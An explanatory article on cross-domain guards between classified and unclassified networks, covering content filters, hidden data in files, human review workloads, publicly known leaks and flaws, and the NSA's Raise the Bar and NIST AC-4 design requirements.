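Word lists have survived partly because they are easy to understand. An administrator can add a new codeword when it comes into use, and can check the log to see which word caused the guard to stop a message. Certification also discourages replacing them, because a major change to a guard would mean repeating the process. Brown and Charlebois compared five guards on the US approved list and found that they differed little, and that all offered some form of dirty-word search, format checks and label or metadata checks. To avoid recertification, they suggested running any more advanced scanner outside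 the guard and sending the guard the results in a format it already accepts. Their own experiments were on learned classifiers, programs that assign a classification to a text after training on labelled examples.

### Hidden content and rebuilt files

The examples so far assume that the guard can find all the text in an item, which is reasonable for a position report but not for an office document or PDF. The NSA's *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008) describes eleven kinds of content that a PDF may contain without its author realising. They include attached files, reviewers' comments, invisible layers, old form entries and metadata such as the author's name.

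Text deleted from a PDF, for example, can remain in the file. A PDF consists mainly of numbered objects, such as pieces of text and images, and a table that gives the location of each one. When a program saves a small change, it may simply add the new objects and an updated table to the end of the file. PDF viewers follow the new table and show the new version, but the old text is still in the file, where anyone with suitable software can recover it. An index that the author added to speed up searches may also retain words from passages since deleted.

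Other content is in the file but invisible on the page, such as white text on a white background or a paragraph behind a picture. A large photograph displayed at a small size may also contain details too small to see.

A dirty-word search of the raw file would miss much of this, because PDF files usually store text compressed. The guard has to decompress and interpret the file first, which requires a lot of complex software. The PDF specification alone ran to 1,310 pages in 2008. By 2016, ISSE could handle more than 140 file types. Its developers used a commercial product, Purifile, to inspect Microsoft Office files and wrote the other filters themselves.

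From 2010 the NSA published detailed guidance for people who write this software. It covered the Office 2007 and Office 2003 formats that year and PDF in 2011, and by early 2018 similar guides covered many image formats, web pages and video. Many of the guides go through a format element by element and consider three risks. *Data attack* is content that could harm the program that opens the file, *data hiding* is the use of the format to conceal information, and *data disclosure* is the release of information the user did not mean to share. They recommend how a filter should inspect each element or make it safe.

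Files can also contain other files. A report may include a spreadsheet that contains a photograph with the camera's location in its metadata. X-ARBITOR, the Air Force's successor to ISSE, takes apart the report, then the spreadsheet, and so on until nothing is left to open. *X-ARBITOR*, a 2021 fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, calls this recursive decomposition. The guard can then send each part to a filter for its type. A digitally signed policy sets the order of the filters, and the guard uses cryptography to enforce it.

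The weakness of inspection is that the filter's author has to know every place where something could hide. An alternative is to extract the information the recipient needs and build a new file from it. Anything the software does not extract stays behind, even if nobody knew it was there. The GCSB suggests simple conversions, such as turning a Word document into a PDF or a slide presentation into a series of pictures. It recommends them mainly as protection against malicious content, but they also help prevent unintended disclosure. According to the NSA's advice on redaction, converting a Word document to PDF removes its version history and tracked changes, and replaces an embedded spreadsheet with a picture of the part that was visible.

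A stricter method divides the work among three programs. The first reads the original file and extracts the text and pictures into a very simple format, the second checks the extracted data, and the third builds a new file from it. An attacker may well be able to take over the first program, since it has to interpret a complicated file from an untrusted source. But the attacker can then pass on only data that satisfies the check, and the checking program can be small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

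X-ARBITOR uses a related technique for structured formats. An engineer describes the format in the Data Format Description Language (DFDL), and general-purpose software uses the description to parse the data. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such tools, says the software turns the data into XML, so the guard can apply ordinary schema and Schematron rules. The software then uses the same description to write the data back into its original format. AFRL says that this lets it add a filter without changing any code. The description still has to be written carefully, because an error in it could let bad data through.

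The NSA's procedure for rebuilding PDF files removes scripts, attachments and working forms, so it is unsuitable when the recipient needs to fill in a form. It also leaves some hidden content. Adobe's software removes text that matches or nearly matches the background, but leaves text that differs a little more. It also leaves images behind other images, because the overlap may be legitimate. The NSA acknowledged this remaining risk and advised careful manual review before the conversion. No rebuilding method removes a secret in the visible text, because the software is supposed to keep that text.

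### The reviewer's queue

When filters cannot clear a file or message, guards send it to a human reviewer. In ISSE, a file that fails a filter leaves the transfer queue and goes to a reviewer's inbox, and the organisation running the guard can require one or two reviewers. Radiant Mercury has an "Information Review Process" for unformatted data, and according to the Navy's budget document, nonstandard messages, including some imagery, need a "reliable human reviewer". AFRL also lists "Reliable Human Review" among X-ARBITOR's functions, along with database replication and printing.

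A filter can find metadata and deleted text that the reviewer would never see on the screen, while the reviewer can recognise that "the boat up north" refers to a submarine. It therefore makes sense to rebuild a file before showing it to the reviewer, so that the reviewer sees the version that will be released.

How well this works depends heavily on how many items the filters send to the reviewer. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that a guard handles 10,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% should not be released. Its word list catches 90% of those and also flags 5% of the harmless messages. Then:

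- Of the 50 messages that should not go, the list catches 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,950 harmless messages, it flags about 497.
- The reviewers receive about 542 messages, of which 45, or 8%, are true alarms.

In general, if *p* is the share of messages that should not go, *c* the share of those that the list catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags, the proportion of true alarms is

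pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The result is low because harmless messages are much more common, even though the list looks fairly accurate on each kind of message separately.

At three minutes a message, reviewing the queue takes 27 hours a day, or about four full-time reviewers. Eleven of every twelve messages they open are harmless, which very likely makes them less attentive, given the earlier reports of reviewers who approved everything unread. If they wrongly approve one in five of the true alarms, nine more messages get out, nearly twice as many as the list misses.

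Reviewers can also be too cautious. *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, a US Army report (Arnold, 2016), mentions anecdotal evidence that security officers who review data by hand tend to block it whenever they are uncertain. This may not contradict the accounts of careless approval, since officers have good reason to be cautious when they review a few files and expect the blame for a leak, and to hurry when they face hundreds of files and impatient users. Neither set of anecdotes comes with error rates, and I would not put much weight on either.

 

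A better list would still leave reviewers with mostly false alarms unless it flagged far fewer harmless messages. If it caught 99% of the bad messages, it would miss only one every two days, but reviewers would still have about 547 messages a day to read. Halving the false alarms instead would cut the queue to about 294, with 15% true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the list could flag no more than about 0.45% of harmless messages, less than a tenth of the original rate.

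A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each wrongly approves one true alarm in five, both will do so in one case out of 25, and fewer than two of the 45 messages will get out. The second review takes up to 54 hours of work a day. It helps less if the second reviewer knows that a colleague has approved the message and tends to go along with it. Neither reviewer sees the five messages that the list missed. To find those, people would have to read all 10,000 messages, which would take 500 hours a day.

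Users can also shorten the queue by correcting problems before they submit a document. An optional component of ISSE lets them review their work, see what the automatic filters flag, and make changes. This should help an honest officer who left a codeword in a document, but it could also help a spy, who can keep rewording a message until it passes. An organisation that offers this feedback therefore has good reason to log the failed attempts.

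The largest flows are too large for regular human review. Gwin and Barrett describe one organisation that moved more than a billion files a year through ISSE, or about 2.7 million a day. If the filters flagged only one file in a thousand, reviewers would receive about 2,700 files a day. Flows of this size are practical only if nearly all the data is structured enough for the guard to release or block it without human review.

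## Failures on the public record

Most guard failures are classified, because describing them could help someone attack a similar device. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has examined cross-domain solutions several times, but its public reports contain very little about the results. The *Cybersecurity* chapter of its fiscal 2017 annual report lists cross-domain solutions among the subjects of a classified report, and the fiscal 2018 chapter mentions further classified assessments.

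The lack of a well-documented public case in which a guard released secrets is therefore weak evidence that guards are reliable. If each serious guard failure had only a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of 100 such failures had.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A soldier who gives documents to a website may face a public trial, and a company that sells a commercial security product has to warn its customers about flaws. But if a guard releases the wrong message, the only record may be an entry in a classified log.

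In unclassified advice in fiscal 2017, DOT&E told the department to minimise its use of cross-domain solutions and monitor them better. At the time, DOT&E was still researching techniques and tools for testing them. Six years later, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a review found that the department needed to evaluate further how well these systems would survive a cyberattack. DOT&E then placed them under its formal oversight, partly to gain "full awareness" of their operational state, which suggests that the Pentagon lacked a complete picture. The evidence that guards were failing is weaker, since the advice to use fewer of them may reflect the principle that every connection adds risk.

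The main public cases, in order of date, are:

| Date | Case | What broke | Was a guard in the path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | US report on a shooting in Baghdad | Blacked-out text was still in the file | None mentioned |
| 2008 | agent.btz infection | Infected flash drive | No |
| 2010 | Disclosures to WikiLeaks | Cleared user copied files to disc | No |
| 2014 | Fox DataDiode | Flaw in an administration page | A diode, which still worked |
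| 2022 | Fox DataDiode | Flaws in the software around the diode | A diode, which still worked |
| 2025 | Messages about air strikes, sent on Signal | Official used a commercial app | No |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 480 data spills at US contractors | Classified data on unclassified systems | Not stated |

### Wrong labels and mistaken releases

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses "data spill" to mean that classified information has appeared on an unclassified system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, documented 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. GAO's analysis found that 58.9% of them, about 480, were data spills. The next largest named category, improper storage, made up 11.5%.

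These figures show that people with clearances and training regularly put classified information in the wrong place. They do not show how many of the spills went through a guard. Many probably did not, since an employee can cause a spill by typing a classified number into an e-mail on an unclassified computer. The count also leaves out the armed forces and any spill that nobody noticed.

Some of these mistakes presumably begin with an incorrect label. To determine whether a fact is secret, American officials usually consult a security classification guide, a document that lists what is classified about a particular programme and at what level. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification* (2022) examined whether the department's components developed and maintained their guides according to the rules.

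An outdated classification guide can defeat several of a guard's checks at once. Suppose a guide lists a radar's range as unclassified, and nobody revises it when engineers fit a more powerful transmitter whose range is secret. An author who follows the guide carefully will label a report on the new radar Unclassified. The label check will pass the report, and the dirty-word search probably will too, because the administrator who wrote the word list used the same guide. A human reviewer who consults the guide will also approve the report. All three checks depend on the same document, so their errors are not independent.

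### Hidden data in a released file

In March 2005, American soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad shot and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage. The US command in Iraq published its investigation as a PDF with the classified passages blacked out. The black bars covered the text but did not remove it, and readers soon recovered the hidden passages, which included soldiers' names and details of checkpoint procedures. Italian newspapers printed the passages. The command took the file down, but copies were already circulating. That December the NSA published advice on how to redact reports safely.

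Public accounts of the case do not mention a guard. The officials who prepared the report had apparently made the decisions they intended about every passage, and the page looked right on the screen, but there was an error in the file. This is one of the clearer cases in which an automatic check would have done better than a second reviewer, who would probably have approved the page as well. A program that extracted all the text and searched it for classification markings could well have caught the mistake.

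### Flaws in the software

The best-documented product flaws concern the Fox DataDiode, a data diode made by the Dutch company Fox-IT. Even a diode needs software around it, because many network protocols require replies that cannot come back through a one-way link. A server on each side therefore handles the ordinary traffic and passes the data through the diode.

The first flaw was in the web page that administrators use to configure these servers. According to CISA's *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), a US government notice, an attacker who tricked an administrator into opening a malicious file could gain control of the server on the attacker's own side and interrupt the flow of data. The diode was unaffected, so data could still travel only in the intended direction. CISA knew of no public tool that exploited the flaw and thought writing one would be difficult. Fox-IT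 fixed the flaw in a new release and advised customers to change their passwords.

The flaws found in 2022 were more serious. Ianis Bernard, a tester at NATO, reported them to the company on 13 July. Fox-IT's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) describes three problems:

- The software did not properly check where it saved incoming files. This mattered only if the customer had enabled file transfers.
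- An attacker could crash the receiving software with a malformed packet.
- The product included an old version of another developer's network-monitoring library, though nobody found a way to exploit it there.

Fox-IT finished the fixes by 26 August. This took 44 days, although the company describes it as less than a month. Fox-IT published the report the following January.

Fox-IT emphasises that the diode's core function was never compromised and that no data could have leaked in any scenario. However, NVD's *CVE-2022-47526*, the entry for the file-saving flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, states that a remote attacker could potentially use the flaw to run programs on the receiving server without any action by a user there.

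Both accounts can be right. An upward diode prevents leaks through its own link, but it can still carry an attack to the high side. An attacker who took over the receiving server on a secret network could damage data there or look for another way out, so Fox-IT's assurance covers the link but not the whole network.

Neither notice reports a real attack, and neither is good evidence that this product was unusually weak. Fox-IT published the flaws, while many guard makers sell mainly to governments and can warn their customers privately. Guards also need much more software that could go wrong, because they have to interpret the contents of files, while the Fox software mostly moves them. Guards' parsers therefore probably have flaws, although few are on the public record.

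### Old and mistaken configurations

A guard with sound software can still release the wrong data if it is misconfigured. No detailed public case of this exists for a named guard, but DOT&E's findings about military networks in general make it plausible. In fiscal 2017, its assessment teams kept finding serious vulnerabilities, many of them in devices and software that administrators had misconfigured or not updated. The office attributed such problems partly to poor procedures and a shortage of skilled staff.

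The following year, DOT&E looked at several decades-old systems that many people believed were safe from modern attacks. It initially found that someone had added newer technology that was not part of the original design or security plan, and that an attacker might be able to get in through it. Guards also stay in service for a long time. Radiant Mercury dates from 1992, and a guard may outlast both the network it was designed for and the people who wrote its rules.

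Adam warns that a cross-domain solution needs maintenance for as long as an agency uses it. The manufacturer has to keep supplying updates, and someone has to replace parts and operating systems when their makers stop supporting them. An update can introduce a new fault, and the testing needed to rule this out takes time, during which an attacker may already know about the old fault.

Rulesets go out of date as well. For example, an administrator might allow a guard to release ships' planned routes during a two-week exercise between two allied navies. If nobody removes the rule afterward, the guard will keep releasing real routes. No filter will raise an alarm, since each message satisfies the rules. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the ruleset with what the organisation currently wants to share. This may be part of what DOT&E had in mind when it asked for better monitoring, though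 its public report does not go into detail.

### Ways round the guard

The most damaging public cases did not involve a guard. In 2008 someone plugged a flash drive carrying a malicious program, later known as agent.btz, into a US military laptop in the Middle East. The program spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the attack in 2010 and attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency. He said the program made it possible to move data to servers under foreign control, but public accounts do not establish how much data, if any, it sent out.

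A flash drive used on both classified and unclassified networks is an unfiltered two-way link between them. It can carry the malicious program to the classified computer and later carry stolen files back to the unclassified network. The Pentagon responded by banning removable media in November 2008, then allowed some use again in early 2010 under tighter rules.

At about the same time, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a clearance and a legitimate account, was copying hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified systems. She saved the files to a rewritable disc, took it out of the secure workplace and later sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that year. Even a perfect guard between SIPRNet and the internet would not have stopped her, because she carried the files out on a disc.

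In November 2010 the Defense Department announced that it was disabling the ability to write to removable media on its classified computers. Organisations that still needed to move data to unclassified systems could keep a limited number of machines for this purpose, and each transfer required two people. In effect, this was a simple release path with the second person as the check, much like the watch officer in the ACCAT Guard. An executive order in October 2011 set up a government-wide programme against insider threats.

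In a December 2018 report on the protection of technical data about missile defence, the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the responsible information officers encrypt such data on removable media, identify who was allowed to use the media, and monitor how much data people moved and of what type. This suggests that some of the facilities it audited were not already doing so. The NSA's own inspector general found in a semiannual report that staff had used flash drives without first scanning them for viruses, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling*. None of the violations was serious enough to require immediate notice to the NSA's director or Congress.

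Messaging apps are a newer way to bypass guards, and they need no disc or flash drive. In March 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app. Another official had added a journalist to the group by mistake. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, which led to two reports that December. One, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), covered the department's use of outside messaging systems for official business. The other, on the incident itself, concluded that Hegseth had sent the number of aircraft and the strike times over an unapproved network a few hours before the strikes, and that this risked harm to American personnel.

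Signal's encryption keeps people who intercept a message from reading it, but it does not check whether the message is allowed to leave the classified system or whether everyone in the group is allowed to read it. A guard cannot check this either if someone reads a fact on a classified screen and types it into a phone.

### How a strict guard can cause more leaks

Some people who bypass a guard only want to get their work done. If the guard holds a map for four hours and moving it on a disc takes ten minutes, an officer with an urgent request has a strong reason to use the disc. The officer may also stop taking the guard's refusals seriously, especially if most of them are mistaken.

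A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *g* be the share of transfers through the guard that release something secret by mistake, *m* the same share for transfers by disc, and *d* the share of all transfers that go by disc. The overall rate of false releases is then

(1 − d)g + dm.

The following figures are invented. Suppose people make 1,000 transfers a week, and 2% of transfers by disc release a secret. A strict guard makes a false release in 0.1% of the transfers it handles, but it is so slow that 10% of all transfers go by disc instead. That gives 0.9 false releases a week through the guard and 2 by disc, or 2.9 in total. A more permissive guard makes twice as many errors per transfer, but only 1% of transfers go by disc, so the total is about 2.2. With these figures, the strict guard is safer only if it drives fewer than about 6% of transfers to disc.

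This is an argument for measuring how people actually move data, but a much weaker one for loosening a guard's rules, because an organisation may also be able to speed up the reviews or block the discs. Nobody has published a good estimate of *d*. The famous cases don't support the argument well either. Manning wanted to disclose the documents, and a faster guard would not have changed her mind. A slow guard is not among the causes given in public accounts of agent.btz.

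The pressure to move data between networks remains, because many military tasks require it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department was still sharing classified information with allies over separate networks, although its strategy called for integrated systems. The department also lacked a standard process for authorising "data-centric" security, which attaches protection to each piece of data and relies less on separate networks. As long as the networks stay separate, people will have to use approved transfer systems or move data some other way.

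### Which layer fails

The public record cannot establish which part of a release path fails most often, because some kinds of failure are much more likely to become public than others. But there is a good engineering argument that the label is a particularly weak part. In *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017) conclude that engineers can build a guard to high assurance, but that being equally sure the labels are correct easily becomes a hard problem in practice. They went on to test learned classifiers as content checks in place of dirty-word lists.

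The Texas proofs had the same limit because engineers can verify that a guard applies its rule, but not that a document's author judged its contents correctly.

Suppose that *u* is the share of documents that should stay on the high side but have a label that permits release. The content checks catch a share *c* of these, and the guard itself malfunctions and releases a secret in a share *e* of cases. When all these errors are rare, the rate of false releases is roughly

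u(1 − c) + e.

If one document in 1,000 is mislabelled and the content checks catch 90% of these, 100 documents per million are wrongly released. If the guard also malfunctions once per million documents, the total is 101. Eliminating every malfunction would reduce the total only to 100, while halving the labelling errors would reduce it to 51.

This reasoning applies only to accidents. An attacker who finds a flaw in a guard can exploit it repeatedly, so *e* would no longer be a small random error. That is the main reason to keep building guards carefully, even if wrong labels cause most everyday mistakes.

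Attackers can also exploit a guard's reliance on labels. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2018 that the theft of passwords and other credentials was among the most common steps leading to a data breach. In fiscal 2023 it found that most of the commands it assessed had effective outer defences, but that its test attackers generally succeeded once inside. An attacker who controls an officer's computer on the high side may be able to put an Unclassified label on a secret file and sign it with the officer's key. Because the label would be permitted and the signature valid, only the guard's content checks could stop the file.

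## Raise the Bar: how the NSA requires a guard to be built, from 2016

Raise the Bar is the National Security Agency's strategy for making cross-domain solutions more secure, with detailed requirements for building, testing and using them. Its known design principles assume that any single part of a guard may have an exploitable flaw. A guard therefore needs several checks that are unlikely to fail in the same way, and a structure that sends every file through all of them.

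### Scope, dates and versions

According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page, the strategy applies to every cross-domain solution that protects classified US government information, and to every one for sale abroad. Adam's briefing describes the export rule more narrowly, as covering products that companies develop for Foreign Military Sales, a programme in which the US government sells equipment to other governments. A guard that a company sells directly to a foreign buyer falls under the NSA's wording but perhaps not Adam's.

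The NSA explains the purpose of Raise the Bar only in general terms, as keeping up with new threats and improving security at a cost agencies can sustain over a guard's lifetime. Eclypsium, a security company, points to weaknesses in the systems that handle classified data and to adversaries who keep trying to exploit transfers between networks. The older guards gave some grounds for concern because most ran on low-assurance operating systems, as Heckman and colleagues had complained in 2012.

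The NSA probably began Raise the Bar in 2016 and issued the first requirements in 2018. Its own public description gives no date, and companies in the guard business give different ones. Mercury's *Cross-Domain Solutions* says the NSA introduced the initiative in 2016. Green Hills Software and Eclypsium give 2018, but they are probably describing a different event, since Green Hills means the first publication of the standards and Eclypsium describes a release of written requirements. A company announcement in ASDNews' *BAE raises the bar for multi-domain cybersecurity* (2019) calls the design requirements recently released, which fits 2018 better than 2016.

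Adam says the NSA updates the requirements every year to address new threats, new technology and newly found vulnerabilities. The last version officials have named in public is 4.1, which is dated 11 July 2022 but titled the 2021 baseline release. Adam and De Silva still cited it in separate official briefings in 2024. Annual updates would have produced several more versions by the end of 2026, but none has been publicly named. Companies still measure new products against the standard, as in a more recent announcement, 01net's *Everfox Launches Latest Version of High Speed Guard*.

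The full requirements are on Intelink, a restricted US government information service with separate sites for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks. Even the unclassified site requires a government smart card. Outsiders know some of the companion documents by title and a one-line description. One sets requirements for diodes and other one-way devices. Another covers the networks on which companies develop and test guards, presumably because an attacker who broke into them could plant a flaw in a guard before delivery.

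### Making agencies upgrade

Older guards can stay in use after new requirements are issued. In January 2022 the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) ordered the NSA to collect information from every agency that had a cross-domain solution connected to a national security system, the legal term for a system that handles classified information or serves military or intelligence purposes. Each agency had to report its progress in upgrading to versions that comply with Raise the Bar. It also needed a plan for meeting the NSA's requirements at every installation, including any funding shortfall that stood in the way. Agencies also had to keep an inventory, confirm that each device had the latest patches, and preserve the logs for investigations.

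These orders suggest that, about four years after the first requirements, many guards did not meet them and no central office had a complete list of the guards in use. The memorandum also let agency heads exempt some military, intelligence and law enforcement systems from its provisions where compliance was impracticable. The agency then had to tell the NSA why it accepted the extra risk.

President Trump rescinded the 2022 memorandum on 12 June 2026, as HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reported. Under its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the NSA's director still tests cross-domain products and sets requirements for them, but has to set those requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee's four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence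 agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. It had 90 days, until 10 September, to decide which directives from the 2022 memorandum to keep, and no decision is public. Raise the Bar predates that memorandum and should survive its repeal, but it is unclear whether agencies still have to report their progress towards it.

### The public counterpart

The nearest public text to the restricted requirements is control AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this catalogue of security measures for US government systems. AC-4 itself only requires a system to enforce approved rules on where information may go. Its numbered enhancements contain the detail, and NIST wrote numbers 3 to 32 mainly for cross-domain solutions. NIST published the fifth revision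 of the catalogue in 2020 and left AC-4 unchanged when it updated other controls in August 2025.

Guard makers sum up the design principles in the acronym RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. The acronym appears in Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, but the NSA's public description of Raise the Bar lists no design principles. NIST's AC-4 control uses nearly the same words. Enhancement 27 calls for redundant and independent filters, and enhancement 28 calls for a structure that makes them "non-bypassable and always invoked". This overlap is good evidence that AC-4 reflects the same design.

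The NIST catalogue is a limited guide to how strict the NSA is, because many of its enhancements contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Enhancement 15, for instance, requires a check for unsanctioned information but lets the organisation define what that is. None of the enhancements sets a maximum rate of false releases. Adam lists a separate government document, from February 2023, that applies the catalogue to cross-domain solutions. Green Hills says Raise the Bar goes well beyond the NIST controls that many agencies use. The company sells an operating system for guards and benefits from a demanding standard, but its claim is plausible because NIST wrote the catalogue for every kind of government system.

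### Taking a file apart and rebuilding it

Enhancement 13 requires the guard to decompose information into parts that the rules can handle separately. For an e-mail, these might be the sender, the recipient, the classification, the text and each attachment. Files inside other files make this harder, so enhancement 5 requires the organisation to limit how deeply people may nest them. A guard whose tools can open only three layers should refuse a file with four.

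Under enhancement 15, the guard then checks for unsanctioned information, which NIST says includes malicious code and information that is inappropriate for release. A virus scan and a dirty-word search therefore each meet part of the requirement.

Enhancement 24 requires the guard to convert incoming data into a normalised format, a single simple form for each kind of content, and to generate a new file from it. The NSA had already recommended a version of this for PDFs. NIST applies it generally to transfers between domains and rates it among the most effective ways to stop attacks and large classes of data theft.

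Rebuilding a file removes data hidden in its structure but may preserve data hidden in its content. If hostile software has hidden a message by making tiny changes to the colours of a photograph, a technique called steganography, a new file with the same colours still carries the message. A photograph of 1,200 by 800 pixels has 2.88 million colour values, three for each pixel. Hiding a single bit in only one value out of a hundred is enough to carry 3,600 bytes, or roughly 600 words.

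Enhancement 25, data sanitization, deals with such content by changing the data. For example, a guard could shrink a photograph slightly and add a little random variation to its colours. An organisation can select aims that include reducing steganography, malicious code, the commands an attacker uses to control that code, and spills of sensitive information. NIST uses the word "minimize", which is realistic because a patient attacker can hide fewer bits and repeat them until some survive. NIST's explanatory note describes wiping disks and destroying paper, which has little to do with filtering, so the list of aims is a better guide to the enhancement's purpose.

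### A single route through the filters

Enhancement 28 requires a linear pipeline, in which each filter passes its output to the next, so that a file cannot bypass any of them. Suppose a guard has three filters, A, B and C, and each can read only the output of the one before it, much as in the Standard Mail Guard. If B doesn't run, C has no input and nothing leaves the guard.

A parallel design gives a copy of the file to all three filters at the same time, and another program waits for their approvals. This is faster, but only that program's count of the approvals prevents the file from leaving too early. If a bug makes the program count a missing answer as an approval, the file leaves after two checks. NIST warns that parallel filtering of a single type of data generally creates problems of this kind.

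The operating system has to enforce the route with both discretionary and mandatory access controls. Discretionary controls are permissions that a file's owner can change, and mandatory controls are rules that the system imposes on everyone. LOCK's type enforcement was a mandatory control, and in enhancement 2 NIST still gives domain and type enforcement as its example of how to separate programs.

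A file takes longer to pass through a linear pipeline than a parallel one. If five filters need two seconds each, it takes ten seconds instead of two. The guard can still finish a file every two seconds, because each filter can start on the next file as soon as it finishes the last. The delay therefore matters most for urgent traffic such as targeting data. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicted that the requirements would affect cost and performance and drive some vendors out of the market.

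Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* extends the rule against bypasses to the hardware and its physical surroundings, since someone who opens the case may be able to run a wire around the filters. Adam lists active anti-tamper protection as a requirement for guards in aircraft, in vehicles or on soldiers, because an enemy might capture the device.

### Rejections and crashes

Enhancement 29 adds an orchestration engine, a program that runs the steps in the right order and checks that each one finishes without an error. Steps can be manual, so the engine can also hold a file until a person has reviewed it.

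NIST distinguishes carefully between an error and a rejection. An error means that a filter behaved abnormally or stopped unexpectedly. A rejection means that the filter worked properly and found that the content broke a rule. The guard must not release the file in either case, but a carelessly written program can easily get this wrong. Compare two possible rules:

- Release the file if every filter has finished and approved it.
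- Release the file unless some filter has rejected it.

Both rules give the same result as long as every filter finishes. If a filter crashes, it neither approves nor rejects the file, so a rule that requires every filter's approval blocks the file, while a rule that blocks only rejected files may release it. Tests with ordinary files would probably not reveal the difference. An attacker could exploit it with a file that crashes the filter, which is often easier to create than one the filter wrongly approves.

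Enhancement 31 prohibits the transfer of content that has failed a check. Under Enhancement 8, the organisation chooses whether to block the data, strip out or modify part of it, or quarantine it.

Under enhancement 26, the guard records what each filter did to each message and the result. Administrators can then confirm that the right filters ran and find out why the guard changed or stopped a message.

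### Filters that do not share code

Enhancement 27 requires at least two independent filters for each type of data. NIST considers filters independent if they use "a different code base and supporting libraries" and run in separate processes. A library is ready-made code that many programs share. NIST gives the example of two JPEG filters that use JPEG libraries from different vendors.

The libraries matter because few programmers write their own code to read JPEGs. Two companies may sell filters that look different but use the same free library to open the picture, so one malformed file could defeat both.

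A rough calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose that each filter misses a share *q* of hostile pictures, and that a share *b* of those misses comes from a cause that affects both filters, such as a common library. The share that gets past both is then about

bq + ((1 − b)q)².

If *q* is 1% and the filters have nothing in common, one hostile picture in 10,000 gets past both. If only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, about one in 925 does, nearly eleven times as many. Almost all of these get through because of the common cause, so reducing either filter's other misses would hardly help.

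"Redundant" also has an unusual meaning here, because both filters have to approve a file, whereas a redundant computer in an aircraft takes over when another one fails. The extra filter therefore reduces false releases but adds false blocks. If each filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless pictures, and they do so independently, the two together reject about 2%.

NIST's definition covers the code but not the rules that the code applies. Two dirty-word searches by different companies count as independent even if they use the same word list, in which case both will pass "the boat up north". Meeting the definition gives good protection against software flaws but very little against a mistake in the organisation's idea of what is secret. Different code can also contain the same error, for example if two programmers misread the same ambiguous sentence in a format's specification.

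Enhancement 30 requires the filtering to use several processes, which are running programs that each have their own area of memory. If a hostile file crashes or takes control of one filter, the operating system keeps the damage from spreading directly to the others.

### One-way hardware and separate components

Software that controls the direction of a flow can have bugs, so Enhancement 7 calls for hardware that enforces one-way flows. NIST gives the data diode as an example. A two-way guard can have a separate path for each direction, each with its own filters and diode.

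Owl, which sells diodes, says in its note on one-way transfer that Raise the Bar treats them as essential when one of the networks is less trusted, such as an unclassified network or the internet. No public official document states this rule. The NSA sets technical requirements for diodes, so it evidently expects some guards to use them, but how often it requires them is not public.

The parts of a guard must also be separate from each other. A large guard may have one filter pipeline on the high side and another on the low side, with a small program that carries data between them. Under enhancement 32, that program may not filter anything. It checks the record attached to the data, confirms that filtering is complete, and passes the data on. NIST wants such programs to be as simple as possible, for much the same reason that the engineers of the 1970s wanted a small security kernel.

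On a small device, the separation may depend mainly on the operating system. Collins Aerospace built a compact guard for a Navy combat training system on a Green Hills operating system that keeps applications apart even when they share a processor chip. Green Hills says this was the first real-time operating system, one built to respond within fixed time limits, to be part of a successful Raise the Bar certification. A guard like this answers at least part of Heckman and colleagues' 2012 complaint.

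### Where a person decides

The watch officer in the ACCAT Guard read every reply. NIST now expects organisations to use automatic filters wherever the decision can be fully automated. Where it can't, enhancement 9 provides for human review to replace or supplement the filters. The organisation chooses which flows need a reviewer and under what conditions.

Enhancement 9 sets no limit on how many files a reviewer may have to handle and requires no test of whether reviewers notice mistakes, so an organisation could comply with a single overworked reviewer. NIST requires much more of the filters, which must be redundant, finish without errors and leave a record of each result.

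### One photograph through the pipeline

Suppose an officer on SIPRNet wants to send a port authority a photograph of a flooded quay. The original also showed a secret antenna, which she has cropped out. The JPEG file still contains the coordinates where the photograph was taken. It also contains a thumbnail, a small preview that the camera made before she cropped the picture, which still shows the antenna.

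A guard that follows AC-4 might handle the file as follows. The numbers in brackets are those of the enhancements.

1. The guard confirms from the internal structure of the file that it is a JPEG, since anyone can change a file's name (12).
2. It separates the picture, the thumbnail, the metadata and the security label. The ruleset does not allow thumbnails or coordinates, so the guard removes both (13, 15).
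3. A filter decodes the picture into a plain grid of colour values and checks its size. Another program searches the picture for classification markings, using character recognition (15, 24).
4. The guard shrinks the picture slightly and varies the colours at random to destroy hidden data (25).
5. It generates a new JPEG from the grid (24).
6. A filter from a different supplier, with its own JPEG library and its own process, decodes the new file and repeats the checks (27, 30).
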